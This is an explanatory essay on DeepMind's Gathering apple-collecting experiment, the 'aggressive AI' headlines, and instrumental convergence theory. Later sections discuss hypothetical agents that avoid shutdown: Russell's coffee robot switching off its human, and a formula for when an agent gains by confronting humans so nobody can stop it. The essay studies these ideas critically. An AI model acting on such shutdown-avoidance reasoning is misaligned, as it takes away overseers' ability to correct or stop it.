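# DeepMind's Gathering game, the "aggressive AI" headlines, and what the experiment shows about instrumental behaviour

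## What DeepMind's experiment did and found

Gathering is a two-player video game in which software agents collect apples. Researchers at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built it to study when self-interested agents cooperate and when they fight, and reported their results in February 2017. Each agent earned a point for every apple and could also fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent from the game. Firing the beam earned no points, but agents trained where apples were scarce still learned to fire it often, and those trained where apples were plentiful fired it less. Newspapers soon described the AI as "highly aggressive".

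The shooting looks like a simple case of instrumental behaviour, behaviour that occurs because it helps to achieve something else. The agents' final goal was apples, and removing a rival from play leaves more of them for the shooter. The details of the experiment determine how well it supports this reading, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets them out in full.

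### Learning from reward

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step, an agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, so at DeepMind's default of 0.99, an apple 69 steps away counts about half as much as an apple now.

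The particular method was Q-learning. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Experience corrects the estimate by this rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose an action earns no reward, has a current estimate of 4, and leads to a situation whose best action has an estimate of 5. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, its estimate rises to 4.095. The estimate for an action that never earns a point can therefore rise because of the situation it leads to. Gathering has far too many possible screens to store the estimates in a table, so a neural network computes the estimates.

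### The Prisoner's Dilemma

DeepMind's team wanted a richer version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a clash between individual and common interest. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. In the version that Leibo and colleagues print, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
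|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The reward for mutual cooperation, conventionally written R, is 3, and the punishment for mutual defection, P, is 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, which is 4, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S, which is 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

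Game theorists call the first of those pressures greed (T is greater than R, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it) and the second fear (P is greater than S, so mutual defection beats being the only cooperator). In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) use these words only for differences between payoffs, not for thoughts or feelings. Either pressure is enough to make a game a social dilemma, provided that R exceeds both P and S and that 2R exceeds T + S. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both pressures. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear, since the only reason to defect there is safety when a partner may not turn up.

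Cooperation is a single move in all these games, but in real life it extends over time and comes in degrees, and people must learn how to do it. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps in which some policies count as cooperating and others as defecting, and in which the long-run payoffs of those policies, arranged in a two-by-two table, satisfy the inequalities above. They sorted the policies using a measure of behaviour with two cut-offs, which in Gathering was aggressiveness. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperating, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

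### The rules of Gathering

The game runs on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees only 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. In its view, it appears blue and its rival red. It has eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right, rotate left or right, fire the beam, and stand still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

An agent earns 1 point for collecting an apple, which reappears after a set time. The beam travels straight ahead of the agent. Two hits tag the rival, removing it from the game for a set number of steps. A tag changes neither agent's score, so under the rules tagging can only help an agent by reducing competition for the apples. Researchers still use the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has a version with the same two hits and a removal of 25 steps.

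Each agent had its own network, small even for 2017, with two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each action. The agents acted at random early in training, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. Neither agent had a model of the other, so each learned as if the other were a part of the environment whose behaviour slowly changed.

### Scarcity, time out and the beam

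Leibo and colleagues varied how many steps an apple took to come back, which controlled how scarce apples were, and how many steps a tagged agent stayed out, which they called the conflict cost. The longer a tagged agent stays out, the more it loses and the longer the shooter has the apples to itself.

The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes) on each combination of settings, then measured how often the agents fired their beams. They calculated this rate by dividing the number of beam actions by the time both agents were in play. The rate was high where apples came back slowly or time outs were long, and lower where apples were abundant or time outs were short. Differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed the rate, it almost always increased it.

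The researchers kept scarcity fixed throughout each training run. They trained one set of agents entirely in a world where apples regrew slowly and another entirely in a world where they regrew quickly, then compared the two. No agent in the published results lived peacefully amid plenty and then began tagging its neighbour when apples became scarce. The wording of the public blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, could easily suggest otherwise. In it, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote that "as the number of apples is reduced, the agents learn" that tagging may be better for them. The researchers made that reduction between training runs.

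A single policy could still fire the beam more often when few apples are in view, because its actions depend on what is in view. The beam-use rate averages over moments with few apples and moments with many, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Did aggression pay?

A high rate of fire does not show that firing benefited the agent, so Leibo and colleagues tested what aggressive policies earned by putting agents trained in different worlds into the same game. The cooperators were policies from worlds with abundant apples and short time outs, which had learned little aggression. The defectors came from worlds with scarce apples and long time outs. The researchers matched policies drawn from the two pools for an episode, entered the points in the corresponding cell of a payoff table, and repeated this until the averages settled. They built a separate table for each combination of apple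 timer and time out, so the same pools met under many conditions.

Some of the tables were not dilemmas, and most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear present. There was greed because an aggressive agent that met a peaceful one could remove it and take all the apples. There was fear because a peaceful agent did worse against an aggressive one than either agent did in a mutual fight, which is what P greater than S means. Two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each got some time alone to collect apples. A peaceful agent never tried to tag its aggressive rival, so it never got that time.

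In these settings, an agent collected more apples by being aggressive, whether its rival was peaceful or aggressive. But two aggressive agents collected less than two peaceful ones would have, because an agent gathers nothing while it is out of the game.

### Wolfpack and the size of the network

In the companion game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey. When one of them touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are near. The larger reward reflects the premise that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers that might take it from a lone wolf. Cooperation here means hunting together, and the experiment measures defection by how far the average number of wolves at a capture falls below two.

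Bigger bonuses for joint captures and a wider radius led to more joint hunting. Under some policies, the wolves met first and then hunted the prey together, while under others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before closing in. Wolfpack's payoff tables contained Prisoner's Dilemmas too, along with Chicken and Stag Hunt games.

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the games the same and changed the learners. They varied the discount factor, the number of past steps stored for training each network (either the default 100,000 or a million), and the number of units in the network.

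| Change to the agents | Tagging in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

The effect of the discount factor in Gathering fits the idea that tagging is a means to collecting more apples. Aiming and firing take time now, and the benefit, a period of undisturbed collecting, comes later, so an agent that gives later rewards little weight has less to gain from tagging. The effect also disappeared, as expected if tagging is a means, when apples came back so fast that one agent could not keep up with them. Even the far-sighted agents did not learn to tag then, since removing the rival would have freed no apples that they could use.

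A larger store of experience holds more examples of what the other agent does, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that learning to dodge benefits more from those examples than learning to hit does. In Wolfpack, the extra experience gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

The network-size result drew the most attention, partly because in the paper Leibo and colleagues describe the number of hidden units as a stand-in for "cognitive capacity". In their blog post, they reported that larger networks tried to tag more often at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, however, larger networks cooperated more, so the results don't show that smarter agents are more aggressive in general. In both games, the larger networks did more of whatever was harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while paying almost no attention to the other player, but hitting a moving rival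 twice takes much more attention. In Wolfpack, an agent can hunt alone without regard to its partner, but hunting together requires coordination.

This account of the curves is plausible and explains both games with one idea, but it remains an interpretation. A direct test would have compared how accurately small and large networks aim, and the paper gives no such figures.

### Shots and hits

The beam-use rate is a proxy with a weakness that Leibo and colleagues do not discuss. It counts all shots, including those that miss, and firing has no penalty except using up a step. Where apples return slowly, an agent will often have no apple within reach, so wasting a step loses it very little, and Q-learning gets only a weak signal to discourage pointless shots. Some of the rise in firing under scarcity could therefore be idle firing, though this is inferred from the rules, not measured. Leftover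 randomness does not explain the rise, because with one action in ten random and eight actions to choose from, chance produces about one shot in 80 steps whether apples are scarce or not.

The way the rate is calculated may also inflate the effect of the time-out setting in particular. The rate divides an agent's shots by the number of steps when both agents are in the game. It is unclear from the description whether the count includes shots fired while the rival is out. If it does, longer time-outs would raise the rate even if agents fired no more often. For example, 50 shots in a 1,000-step episode would give a rate of 0.05 if both agents were present throughout, but 0.1 if they were both present for only 500 steps.

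The payoff tables are the best reply to both doubts because they measure how many apples the agents collected. An agent that only fired its beam into empty squares would not collect more against a peaceful rival than a second peaceful agent would. The aggressive policies did collect more, in every setting that came out as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents also took turns removing each other, while a peaceful agent never got time alone with the apples. That pattern is hard to explain unless the tags themselves mattered, even though the aggressive policies were trained where apples were scarce and may also have learned other useful habits there, such as racing for each apple as it appears. Not every missed shot was aimless, either. One frame in the paper shows a player directing its beam at the place where the apples reappear as its rival walks towards them.

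An overlapping team ran a follow-up experiment, published as *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). They placed a group of agents on a map where apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and never regrow once a patch is bare. In this game, a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps. The researchers tracked how much time agents spent tagged out instead of how many shots they fired, which is a better measure because it counts only hits. Early in training, when apples were plentiful, the agents gained nothing from the beam and quickly stopped using it. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map in each episode. At about the 1,500th episode they began to tag one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful too.

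The beam in that game is five squares wide, which makes lucky hits more likely. But luck would not explain the steady advantage that Perolat and colleagues found for tagging. Late in training, a policy that tagged earned more on average than one that did not, however many of the other agents were tagging. Their game is also much closer to the popular story than Gathering is, because the same agents left each other alone at first and began fighting after apples became scarce. Even in their game, the change took hundreds of episodes of learning.

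### Habit without memory

In the blog post, Leibo and colleagues suggested that the trained agents approximate "homo economicus", the rational, self-interested individual of economic theory. Their description in the paper is more modest. Many researchers regard the family of algorithms that includes deep Q-learning as the leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, so Leibo and colleagues limit their model to whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit" rather than through conscious deliberation. This description fits the agents better. The agents came to fire because firing had led to more apples over millions of steps, and they never worked out what a rival would do next or how it might respond to an attack.

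Joel Leibo told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer the other agent's intent (Kahn, 2017, *Google just found the one question it can’t yet answer*). An agent that returned to the grid did not remember who had shot it, or that anyone had, so when two aggressive agents tagged each other by turns, they were not retaliating. Leibo also said it would be interesting to build agents that can reason about one another's beliefs and goals.

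## What the newspapers reported and what critics answered

The words "highly aggressive" come from the results section of DeepMind's paper, where Leibo and colleagues applied them to policies that used the beam often. In their public blog post, they left the phrase out and wrote about tagging and behaving "less cooperatively".

The paper, which went online on Thursday 9 February 2017, described policies as aggressive, but by the next day headlines were applying the word to the AI itself. The technology site MobileSyrup (2017) still mentioned incentives in its headline, *Alphabet's Deepmind AI has potential to become highly aggressive when incentivized*. Other headlines referred to stress or desire instead. ScienceAlert, a science news site, ran *Google's new AI has learned to become 'highly aggressive' in stressful situations*, which OODA Loop (2017) copied later that month. HuffPost UK ran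 *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* and offered readers an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

The Daily Express, a British tabloid, went further with the headline "AI WARNING: Google's DeepMind becomes 'highly aggressive' when stressed warns search giant," which the blogger Jed Hartman recorded in *News distortion example* (2017). DeepMind's blog post contained no such warning. It ended with the hope that models of this kind would help people manage economies, traffic and the environment.

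Several outlets also reused quotations from an interview that Joel Leibo gave to Wired. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK both quoted him as saying that greed reflects the "temptation to take out a rival and collect all the apples oneself". That sentence appears word for word in the paper, and the one printed before it comes from a figure caption. The paper defines greed as an inequality between two payoffs, but without the payoff table, the sentence reads like a remark about the agents' character.

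The story came back in 2018. IFLScience opened with reports of an AI that turns aggressive "when it feels it's about to lose", then explained that the study was really about cooperation. In October, the columnist Cheryl Chumley wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that the discovery was made "a few months ago", though it was 20 months old. Chumley also wrote that the systems would "shoot to injure, stop or even kill, if need be", but a tagged agent in Gathering returns after its time out. Chumley took the quotation about greed as a sign that AI might follow humanity's own path.

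### Checking the claims

News stories are good evidence of how people understood the experiment, but the paper's description of the design is a better source on what the agents were like. Several popular claims conflict with that description.

The most colourful claim was that the AI turned aggressive when it felt it was about to lose. ScienceAlert used nearly those words, the Express wrote of "fear of losing", and IBTimes UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* said an AI may attack "if it feels it may lose out". But Gathering has no winner. Each agent's reward depends only on its own apples, so finishing ahead of the rival earns nothing extra. The agents also could not have known that they were behind, because their only input was a picture of the nearby grid and they had no memory to keep count. Nothing in the experiment measured feelings or stress. The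 game-theory term "fear", which IBTimes UK quoted from the paper, may have encouraged the emotional reading, though that is a guess.

Many reports also described agents that started out peaceful and turned on each other as apples ran low. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) called the pair "quite peaceful at the start". But at the start of training, the agents chose every action at random, so about one action in eight was a shot. The researchers changed the scarcity of apples only between training runs, though the wording of DeepMind's own blog post made the mistake easy to make. Kahn correctly reported for Bloomberg that the researchers could vary how frequently apples appeared.

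A third mistake was to treat DeepMind, a company, as a single AI system. ScienceAlert described one "DeepMind AI system" that had beaten the world's best Go players, learned to mimic a human voice and was now using a laser. The Express wrote of a continuing "ruthless streak". A month later, Nature World News (2017) reported that "the Google DeepMind is fully capable of expressing aggression". The agents in Gathering were small networks that learned only this game, and their only connection to the Go program was that the same company built both.

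Coverage of the effect of network size was more mixed. According to ScienceAlert, greed and aggression set in "only when" the team tested "more and more complex forms of DeepMind". The researchers compared just two sizes, and the larger network only added to an effect that scarcity already had. Kahn and Engadget both gave the researchers' explanation, the difficulty of aiming, and Kahn added that the effect was reversed in Wolfpack. Hess's article in the magazine Inverse, *Smarter Robots Are More Likely to Stab Each Other in the Back*, came close to retracting its own headline, concluding that you can't judge from intelligence alone whether a robot is likely to kill you.

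The headlines were often more alarming than the text. Kahn's story ran in one newspaper as *Google just found the one question it can't yet answer*, in IoT World Today (2017) as *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*, and in TechCentral as *Will robots kill us? Google finds out…*. Kahn's own first line was about "our robot overlords", which gave the editors some basis for alarming headlines.

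ScienceAlert deserves credit for telling readers that a successful tag brings no extra reward, which is what makes the shooting interesting, and for describing Wolfpack at length. Both matter more than its choice of verbs. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) had also reported on the first day that tagging brought no extra reward. HuffPost UK covered Wolfpack, but wrote that without lasers the agents would have ended up with equal numbers of apples, "so the aggression was rewarded". This is true of an aggressive agent that meets a peaceful one, but not of two aggressive agents, which both lose by fighting. As Hartman pointed out, the Express did not mention the cooperative game.

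Some writers extended the result to humans. In *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, published in Fortune, Morris (2017) inferred that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another" and would "presumably" treat humans in their way the same. The first claim is fair for these agents, which had no built-in restraint because the rules never penalised a shot. The data don't support the claim about humans, because the game contained none. Morris also noted that designers could give future robots rules that override their narrow goals. ZME Science went furthest, connecting the result to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined paperclip machine, which pursues its one goal by turning every available material, including people, into paperclips. The article said the experiment suggested that this was not "such a far-fetched scenario".

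The paperclip machine and DeepMind's agents both pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. But the machine devises its own means, whereas DeepMind's researchers gave their agents a beam as one of eight possible actions. ZME Science offered no argument for comparing the two despite this difference.

### The critics' replies

Mike Loukides, a vice president at the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argued in *Artificial intelligence* (2017) that the experiment tells us "nothing at all". He wrote that nobody should be surprised when an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it to. The AI would not work out a rule against shooting by itself, and it could hardly have a crisis of conscience unless someone had programmed it with "some sort of guilt module". Loukides argued that machines learn only what people tell them to learn, so people who don't want them to shoot should build software that can't.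 His essay ends with the line "Don't give your AIs guns." The World Economic Forum republished it as *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay* (2017).

*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a post from REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems at Utrecht University, made a similar reply. REINS was "surprised that they are surprised", since whether cooperation is rewarded depends on the game. The post warned readers against crediting the system with "compassion" or "morality" because it had learned to cooperate. All one could say for now was that "it optimises a function". The same reasoning applies to the opposite mistake in the headlines, since an agent that attacks because attacking is rewarded has not become cruel.

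The strategy scholar Ken Payne contrasted the agents with human beings in more detail in *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines*, a post on the blog Defence-in-Depth. He argued that the agents fought or cooperated for individual gain, while human cooperation grew out of war between groups. When many fighters can concentrate their force on a few, the larger side gains a disproportionate advantage, so groups whose members cooperated tended to win. Over a very long time, that pressure helped to produce empathy, group loyalty and the ability to judge what others believe. DeepMind's agents have no such history. Payne called their choices "rational", which implies more calculation than they did, because they had only acquired habits that brought them reward.

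### How far the objection reaches

The reply that the agents merely followed their incentives combines three claims, all of which Loukides makes in a short essay: that the result was unsurprising, that the agents had no aggressive motive, and that the result therefore shows nothing about risk. The first two are largely right, but the third does not follow from them.

DeepMind's researchers would have agreed with much of the claim that the results were unsurprising. In their blog post, they wrote that agents with enough apples learned to coexist "rather naturally", and in the paper they singled out the effect of network size, not scarcity, as possibly the most interesting. The REINS author got that effect backwards, writing that more complex strategies led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, and then called the difference "fairly obvious". Since an expert found the opposite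 result obvious, the real one was less obvious than the post suggested and was worth testing by experiment.

An expected result can also be informative. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* conceded that the findings "might seem obvious" but still called the work vital. Before the experiment, one could reasonably guess that tagging would increase an agent's reward, but it was less certain that simple learners would discover this, since a tag is hard to land and brings no reward by itself.

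The critics have a stronger case about motive, and the experiment supports it. If the agents had a taste for attacking others, they would have attacked even in the settings with the most apples, where they did not learn to tag. But the absence of an urge to fight does not explain why the agents fought in other settings, which they did because it was useful.

This is why we can infer so little about risk from the absence of a motive. An agent that is shot misses the same number of apples whether its attacker is angry or just well trained. Loukides partly concedes this, writing that a computer would shoot only "if it's part of an efficient strategy for winning", and not out of reflex, fear or fun. Apart from the word "winning", this is a good description of instrumental behaviour. Loukides also says DeepMind's research "suggests" this, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that we learn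 nothing from it. If machines shoot when shooting is efficient, the people who build them need to know when it is efficient, and the experiment partly answers that for one small game.

The claim that machines learn only what we tell them to learn has a similar weakness. DeepMind's researchers chose the reward and the available actions, and the agents' behaviour followed from those choices, but the researchers rewarded collecting apples, not tagging. They could predict that agents would use tagging because the game was simple. The designer of a more complicated system may not be able to predict its tactics.

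Taking away the gun would certainly have stopped the tagging. That remedy works when the harmful action is separate from the useful ones, as firing the beam was. Leibo and colleagues mention that an agent can also defect without a weapon, by blocking a rival's path. Blocking requires only the ability to move, which an agent needs to gather apples.

Critics still make this objection about much newer systems. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues that evidence of "behavioral autonomy" in AI companies' safety experiments disappears once one examines the procedure, training and instructions. It adds that alarming findings attract attention and keep the research funded. Both are good reasons to read such experiments closely. But tracing a behaviour to a system's training only shows where it came from. Systems in ordinary use also have training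 and instructions, so they could behave the same way under similar conditions.

Loukides, Hartman and the REINS author were responding to stories about a bad-tempered AI, and did not ask whether agents with quite different goals would also find it useful to remove rivals or gather resources. Payne came closest to asking this. After explaining why machines would not share human motives, Payne told readers to relax only "to a point", because groups of AIs would still face scarce resources and might come into conflict over them.

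## Theory: how an unrewarded attack can serve another goal

A tag in Gathering earns no points, so it can raise an agent's score only by leaving the agent enough extra apples to make up for those it missed while aiming. A small calculation shows when this happens. It uses illustrative numbers and leaves out most of the game, so it is not DeepMind's model.

Suppose apples appear at a rate of *a* per step, and one agent can gather at most *c* = 0.5 apples per step. Two peaceful agents share the apples equally. An attacker spends *k* = 5 steps aiming and gathers nothing in that time. It then has the apples to itself for *N* = 25 steps, the same time out as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Its net gain from one tag, in apples, is:

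$$G = N\left[\min(c,a) - \min(c,a/2)\right] - k\,\min(c,a/2)$$

The first term is the extra harvest while the rival is out, and the second is the harvest lost while aiming. When *a* is 0.2, two peaceful agents collect 3 apples each in 30 steps. An attacker collects none for 5 steps and then 5 apples in the next 25, which is 2 more than it would have collected peacefully. When *a* is 1.0, both agents are already gathering as fast as they can, so the attacker gains no apples by removing its rival and loses 2.5 while aiming.

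| Apples per step | Time out (steps) | Discount factor | Net gain from one tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | none | +2.0 |
| 1.0 | 25 | none | −2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | none | 0 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.99 | about +1.6 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.8 | about −0.17 |

The last two rows discount each apple from the first aiming step. With these numbers, tagging raises the discounted return only if the discount factor is above about 0.87.

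The calculation therefore explains why agents fired more when apples were scarce, time outs were long and the discount factor was high. It does not explain why beam use rose gradually as apples became scarcer. With a time out of 25 steps, tagging yields a net gain when *a* is below a threshold of about 0.83, but not above it. The gain peaks at 5 apples when *a* is 0.5. As apples become scarcer than that, it shrinks instead of growing, because there are fewer to win.

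The gradual rise probably comes from things the calculation omits. In the game, apples come back unevenly, shots may miss or serve no purpose, and the rival can shoot back.

### Many goals, one means

The result would be the same for anything else that both agents collect and that can run short. The thesis of instrumental convergence is much broader. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include survival, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire resources and "to eliminate potential threats to itself".

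Bostrom credited the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible.

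Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower must hold back. Most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Similarly, tagging in Gathering earns no reward itself but can help an agent collect more apples.

Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would help them, whereas DeepMind's agents learned this by trial and error. He also warned that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that compete with others of similar power. In Gathering, the agents are equally powerful, and two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones.

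### The coffee robot

In September 2019, several well-known AI researchers publicly debated the thesis. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had just published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, humans connect the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social status. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they did not need to develop a survival instinct. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

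*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a toy problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in reply. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the human would switch the agent off. Russell stressed that this takes "no desire for power, no built-in emotions", only the aim of fetching the coffee.

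The words "however small" hold only if pressing the button has no drawback. Suppose instead that pressing it takes one step, and that the human would otherwise stop the agent with probability *p*. Pressing multiplies the discounted value of the coffee by γ, while not pressing multiplies it by 1 − *p*. The agent should press only if *p* is greater than 1 − γ, which is 1% at a discount factor of 0.99. Tagging involves the same kind of trade-off, in which the agent accepts a delay now in return for less interference later.

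LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He added that designers could add new terms when unforeseen problems appeared, much as societies use laws to correct people and companies. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes. LeCun also held that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives.

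Zador questioned whether attacking the human would be the best policy in a realistic world, where humans might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that the attack was optimal in the problem as defined, and that a robot no one can switch off is one of the outcomes people want to avoid.

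Russell was right that an attack needs no drive to dominate, which is a full answer to the article's main argument. Zador was right that whether it pays depends on its cost. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) contains a simple model of that cost. An agent earns one unit of reward per step and faces a probability *p* of shutdown at each step. It can instead spend one step and a further cost *C* on confronting humans, after which nobody can shut it down. Confrontation pays if

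$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up only about 3.74. If the risk stays at 1%, the formula gives a negative limit for the agent with the 0.9 discount factor, so it would not confront humans even if *C* were zero. But the model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which Zador doubted.

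LeCun's point about safeguards is harder to settle with a formula. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, develops it by separating two machines that are easy to conflate in Russell's example. One can only fetch coffee, and for it the human's off button is just another output. The other can carry out any spoken request, so it must work out that nobody wants the coffee frozen to prevent spills or brought by way of Timbuktu. It would be odd for a machine to understand all this but not that killing someone ruins the errand. Commenters replied that a machine can understand people perfectly well and still pursue a slightly wrong objective, such as satisfying as many requests as possible.

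Gathering's beam closely resembles Russell's button, although neither side in 2019 was discussing the game. Using either one brings no direct reward but removes someone who would interfere with the task. The interference differs, since Russell's human might end the agent's work, while a rival in Gathering takes a share of the apples and may shoot back. Russell's conclusion is also a deduction about the best possible policy, whereas DeepMind's agents learned through ordinary training that tagging got them more apples.

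That makes the experiment useful evidence for Russell's side, but only about the simpler kind of machine, because nothing in their training gave DeepMind's agents any understanding of what people want. LeCun granted that machines that could find new strategies for an objective already existed in games and simple simulations, but said in 2019 that nobody had a good design for one that could do so in the real world.

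### Following incentives

Critics such as Loukides responded to the headlines by pointing out that DeepMind's agents only did what their rewards favoured. This is true, and it is compatible with the claim that the tagging was instrumental. An agent follows its incentives when its behaviour leads to reward, and that behaviour is instrumental when it leads to reward by bringing about something else that is useful.

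Everitt, Carey and colleagues formally defined this idea in *Agent Incentives* (2021). In one of their examples, a system chooses posts for a user to maximise clicks. A post can attract clicks directly, or it can change the user's opinions so that later clicks become more likely. To isolate the second route, they ask how many clicks an ordinary post would receive if the user held the opinions that some other post would have produced. If the number changes, the system can influence clicks through the user's opinions, and it may have what they call an "instrumental control incentive" over those opinions.

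The same test works for a tag. If the attacker aims and fires as before but the rival stays in play, then in the calculation above the attacker gathers 0.1 apples per step instead of 0.2, and its 5 steps of aiming are wasted. All of the benefit comes from the rival's absence, so the agent was following an incentive to control whether the rival was in the game.

This kind of incentive affects what the best policy is, but a trained agent may not find that policy. The behaviour of DeepMind's agents therefore adds evidence that they tagged to get apples, since they did not learn to tag where apples were most plentiful.

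*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intentionally causes an outcome when that outcome is its reason for choosing a policy. It is debatable whether an agent that has only acquired habits can have reasons, but behaviour can be instrumental without them.

The critics' objection still holds as a point about design. Removing the beam would have stopped the tagging, and so would a large enough penalty. In the calculation, a fine of 3 points per tag would stop an attack when *a* is 0.2 and the attack gains 2 apples, but not when *a* is 0.5 and it gains 5. A designer who set the fine after watching agents in the poorer world would find them tagging again in the richer one. So LeCun's remedy works in principle, but designers have to know how much an attack could gain in conditions they may not have tested.

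### From useful to catastrophic

Gathering's agents had a single goal and nothing to weigh against it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows why this matters by dividing the instrumental convergence thesis into increasingly strong claims. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit adds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

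Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not do it, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An agent that cared only about money would have no such reason to hold back. DeepMind's agents were in that position with apples, so once they had learned in training that tagging was useful, they had no reason not to do it.

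On Thorstad's scale, the experiment shows agents pursuing one means to one goal in one kind of world. Every agent wanted apples for itself, so the experiment does not establish even the general form of Goal Realization. An agent that wanted to stand undisturbed in a corner would gain nothing from tagging its rival unless the rival came near, and one that wanted both players to do well would usually have reason not to fire. The experiment also could not test catastrophic pursuit, because a tagged agent always returned to the game.

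In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to establish the broader claims mathematically. They proved that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping more options open tends to be optimal for most rewards, where "most" is counted by shuffling the rewards among the possible states. Shutdown is typically a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal under most of the shuffles. They also conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. DeepMind's finding that far-sighted agents tagged more is an example of this, but one example with one goal cannot confirm a claim about most goals.

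Thorstad objects that this kind of counting is weak evidence of how actual agents will behave. Suppose that, instead of shutting down, an agent could permanently enter a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where it might spend its time counting sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting most agents would choose to go in. If that is correct, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would stay out because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to whether they will resist shutdown.

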